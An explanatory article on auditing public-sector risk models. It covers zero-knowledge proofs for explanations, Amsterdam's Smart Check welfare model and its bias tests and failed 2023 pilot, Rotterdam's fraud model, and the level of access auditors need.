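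A bank that wants to keep its model secret can prove cryptographically that an explanation came from it. *ExpProof* (2025) does this for a version of LIME:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights, so that it can't swap them later. The general structure of the model is public.
2. The customer sends the application together with a random number.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed both correctly with the committed weights.
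4. The customer's software checks the proof.

The customer's random number prevents the bank from running LIME on many random samples and sending the most flattering explanation. The settings can also be public or part of the commitment, so that the bank can't adjust them for each customer.

The computation needed for the proof depends mainly on the number of predictions. LIME runs the model on many variations of the application, and the proof has to cover every score. An explanation that uses 300 variations therefore needs proofs of about 300 predictions, plus a proof of the calculation that combines them.

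The proof also shows only that the bank followed LIME's procedure, not that the resulting attributions are a good guide to the model. For many customers, a smaller proof would be more useful. The bank could prove just two predictions, the score for the real application and the score with an income of €3,000. That would show whether the higher income would have been enough, without anyone having to interpret an attribution.

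## Auditing Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid unfaithful explanations by choosing a model that people can read directly. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for welfare benefits and selected some for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the model and published their findings in June 2025.

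Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces MIT Technology Review's article. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the initial review so that investigators could examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

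The model could flag applications for investigation but could not reject them. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

### Reading a score from its curves

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input. In training, it builds many small decision trees that each use only one input. It takes the inputs in turn, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining errors. Adding up all the trees for one input gives that input's curve, which shows how much each value raises or lowers the score. Some explainable boosting machines also add terms for pairs of inputs.

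To score an application, the model reads one value from each curve, adds them to a fixed starting value, and converts the total t into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Smart Check had 15 inputs and flagged any application with a risk above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of 0.24. With invented numbers, an auditor might see this:

| Part of the score | Applicant's value | Contribution |
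|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −0.30 |
| Assets | €4,000 | +0.25 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.40 |
| Earlier benefits | None | −0.15 |
| Other 12 inputs together | – | +0.10 |
| Total | – | +0.30 |

A total of 0.30 gives a risk of 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the curve for addresses gives +0.20 for two addresses, the same application without the third address would have a total of 0.10 and a risk of 0.52, which is too low to flag. The auditor can therefore ask the city why a third address should count.

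The model calculates its score from these contributions, whereas SHAP or LIME values for an opaque model come from a separate calculation that may not reflect how the model works. The curve also shows whether a fourth address would raise the risk further or lower it, which a single attribution does not show. An auditor can inspect all 15 curves before the model scores anyone and spot one that jumps for no good reason.

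A model can be readable without losing much accuracy. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) compared models that predict long-term unemployment from Swiss administrative data, and explainable boosting machines did nearly as well as the best opaque ones. But an auditor can't tell from the curves how often the model is wrong about women or migrants, and needs the investigators' findings for that.

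### The first bias test

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged some groups more harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

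The inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) describes sensitive information such as age or gender as a frequent cause of bias. Smart Check shows that leaving out such information is not enough to prevent bias, because the remaining inputs can still be related to it.

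In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Whether a model is fair depends on which error rate the auditor compares. Lighthouse published four measures for the original model:

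| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants, how many did it flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% | None |
| Of those it flagged, how many were wrong flags? | 39.6% | 33.3% | For flagged applicants |
| Of all applicants, how many did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% | For flagged applicants |
| Of applicants with nothing to investigate, how many did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% | For everyone |

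The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It is also practical because it doesn't require investigating people the model has cleared.

If the city had removed just enough wrong flags to cut the share of all non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged from 17.7% to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant. The gap would have remained because the figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these records merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch, so the wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants.

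The same change would have widened the gap in the second row. Only 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, down from 33.3%, compared with 39.6% of those on Dutch applicants. Lighthouse warns of this trade-off, in which reducing bias by one definition increases it by another. When the groups differ in how many applications merit investigation, no model that wrongly flags any applications can equalise all four measures.

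### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the nationality gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between being investigation-worthy and inputs that are more common among non-Western applicants. The city had to use nationality to set the weights, although nationality was not an input to the model.

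After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the gap between parents and non-parents grew. The city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood, so only the journalists' tests revealed the increase.

The city had also measured its caseworkers' performance, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the original model's pattern. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

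The Algorithm Register entry is based on this stage of the work. It states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and assesses applications better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September 2025. It lists the model as "out of use" but still contains both claims and doesn't include the pilot's results.

### The live pilot

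In 2023, the city piloted the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and investigations now had real consequences for the applicants. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, but from April to July according to the register.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had designed it to flag fewer. The share of flags that led investigators to a real problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

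The accounts differ on how directly the city could compare the model with caseworkers. MIT Technology Review reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. If Lighthouse is right, "no better than caseworkers" compares the model with caseworkers' performance in an earlier period, possibly with different applicants.

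### Was it drift?

The excess of flags probably has a simpler explanation than drift. Suppose half of the training cases merited investigation, but only one in ten ordinary applications does. If nothing else differs, an application with a score of 0.56 has about a 12% chance of meriting investigation. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.92 for it to correspond to a 56% chance. This mismatch would have existed from the first day, so it would not be drift. Lighthouse also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

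A low threshold does not obviously explain why the bias reversed. Drift is one of at least four other possible explanations. More than a year separated the test applications from the pilot, so the mix of applicants may have changed, or the same circumstances may have stopped indicating the same problems.

The gap between groups could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, it would wrongly flag women 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 of the 800 men and 195 of the 800 women, that probability would be about 4%. Lighthouse has published the real counts for each group, so anyone can do this calculation.

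The reweighting may also have fitted the past data too closely. The city kept it because it closed the gap in that data, but part of that improvement may not have carried over to new applicants.

Finally, investigators may have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences. Caseworkers and the pilot model both wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator finds nothing, so the shared pattern could come partly from how investigators judge these groups.

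To confirm drift, the city would need the individual records. It could run the same frozen model on the test and pilot applications, and compare the average contribution of each input for men and women. If women's scores had risen mainly because of housing, for example, the city could examine that input. It would also have to check whether the live system calculated the input differently than in the test.

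A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to establish. To test for one, the same investigators could judge a random mix of old and new applications without knowing which were which. If they found that women with the same input values merited investigation less often in the new applications, that would be good evidence of concept shift. If they found no difference between the periods, the investigators were more likely the cause of the original difference.

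### What journalists could learn about Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a much less readable model from 2017 to 2021 to select people already on welfare for investigation. It ranked about 30,000 recipients and referred those with the highest scores, an average of about 1,000 a year. Like Smart Check, it added up the results of decision trees, but each of its 500 trees could apply up to nine tests to different inputs. The effect of being a woman therefore depended on the person's other inputs, and no single curve could show it.

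The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the system converted any comment to 1 and a blank field to 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results".

Lighthouse Reports obtained the source code and later the model file. Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the code of the charts' web page included the real records. These had no names or phone numbers, or any labels showing who had broken the rules.

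Each kind of material supported different findings:

| Finding | What it required |
|---|---|
| The training set had 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have been representative | Training data |
| The city had written a bias test that its staff handbook never mentioned | Source code and internal documents |
| The model asks men and women different questions | Model file |
| People with poor Dutch are 2.2 times as likely to get a flag as the same people with good Dutch | Inputs and outputs, with realistic records |
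| Whether the model wrongly flags women more often than men | Outcomes, which the city withheld |

For the language test, the journalists made two copies of the dataset, gave everyone poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and scored both. They used the model file, but a website that returned a score for any record would have been enough. This method separates the effect of an input from the effects of characteristics that tend to accompany it. For example, parents were 1.7 times as common among people scored as high-risk as in the whole dataset. When the journalists changed only parenthood, making everyone a parent of one child, the factor was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that parents share.

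The missing outcome labels limit what these results can prove. A model that flags parents more often may be unfair, or parents may more often report changes in their circumstances late. Even with the labels, the journalists would have had to account for how the city chose whom to investigate, because some people in the training data came from random checks and others from anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups.

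According to a government answer to parliamentary questions, published by the Dutch lower house, an earlier internal audit found that the city had thought carefully about preventing bias. The auditors based this partly on the absence of protected characteristics, such as nationality, from the inputs. But the version Lighthouse obtained used gender, which Dutch equal-treatment law also protects, so reading the list of inputs would have been enough to question the auditors' finding.

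### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

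They argue that black-box tests can reveal a failure but can't show that there are no others, because nobody can try every input. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system being audited. The Rotterdam case supports both positions. Queries revealed the penalty for poor Dutch, but not the shortage of young people in the training data that made the model's treatment of them unreliable.

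For models like these, access to outcomes may matter more than access to the model's internals. Many of the white-box advantages that Casper and colleagues describe concern large neural networks, whose weights can't be understood just by reading them. Anyone with Smart Check's file could read its curves, but the city could see the reversal in the pilot only by comparing investigators' findings for different groups.

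European data-protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over those records. Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that Lighthouse knows of. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on mock data before the developer runs them on the real model.

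The arrangement depends on trust, because the city could have returned invented totals. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, but the city could not reproduce its split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's earlier bias report. A signed manifest of each dataset and model version would have made these discrepancies easier to trace, though it would not have proved that staff ran the tests correctly.

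Outcome records also have to cover enough time. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a working public employment system, used five years of real decisions to examine how disparities changed. Amsterdam's pilot lasted only a few months, which was too short to show whether the new pattern would persist.

### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam tested the model on real applications and found that it failed on both bias and effectiveness. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in November 2023, before the system became permanent. Rotterdam, by comparison, used its model for four years. Amsterdam estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

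On this reading, only the last safeguard, checking the pilot's outcomes, caught the problem. The readable model, the bias test, the reweighting and the approval of the city's data-protection officer all came before the pilot and did not prevent its failure. By then, some applicants had already gone through needless investigations.

Critics think the city should never have started the experiment. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to end it, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and remove age, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes its contribution as valuable.

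Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off. More fundamentally, he doubted that a city may judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, and making the model's curves readable does not resolve that doubt. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a study of an opaque fraud model in a major Dutch city, likewise treats explainability as a matter for the whole decision system, including the institutions around the model.

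The pilot supports part of this criticism. "Investigation-worthy" is a judgement that caseworkers made under imperfect rules, and these labels limit how well anyone can verify the reliability of a model trained on them. But one short trial with a badly set threshold does not prove that no model could do the job. Members of the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

Stopping the model did not remove bias from the process. Applications went back to caseworkers, and the city's analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.
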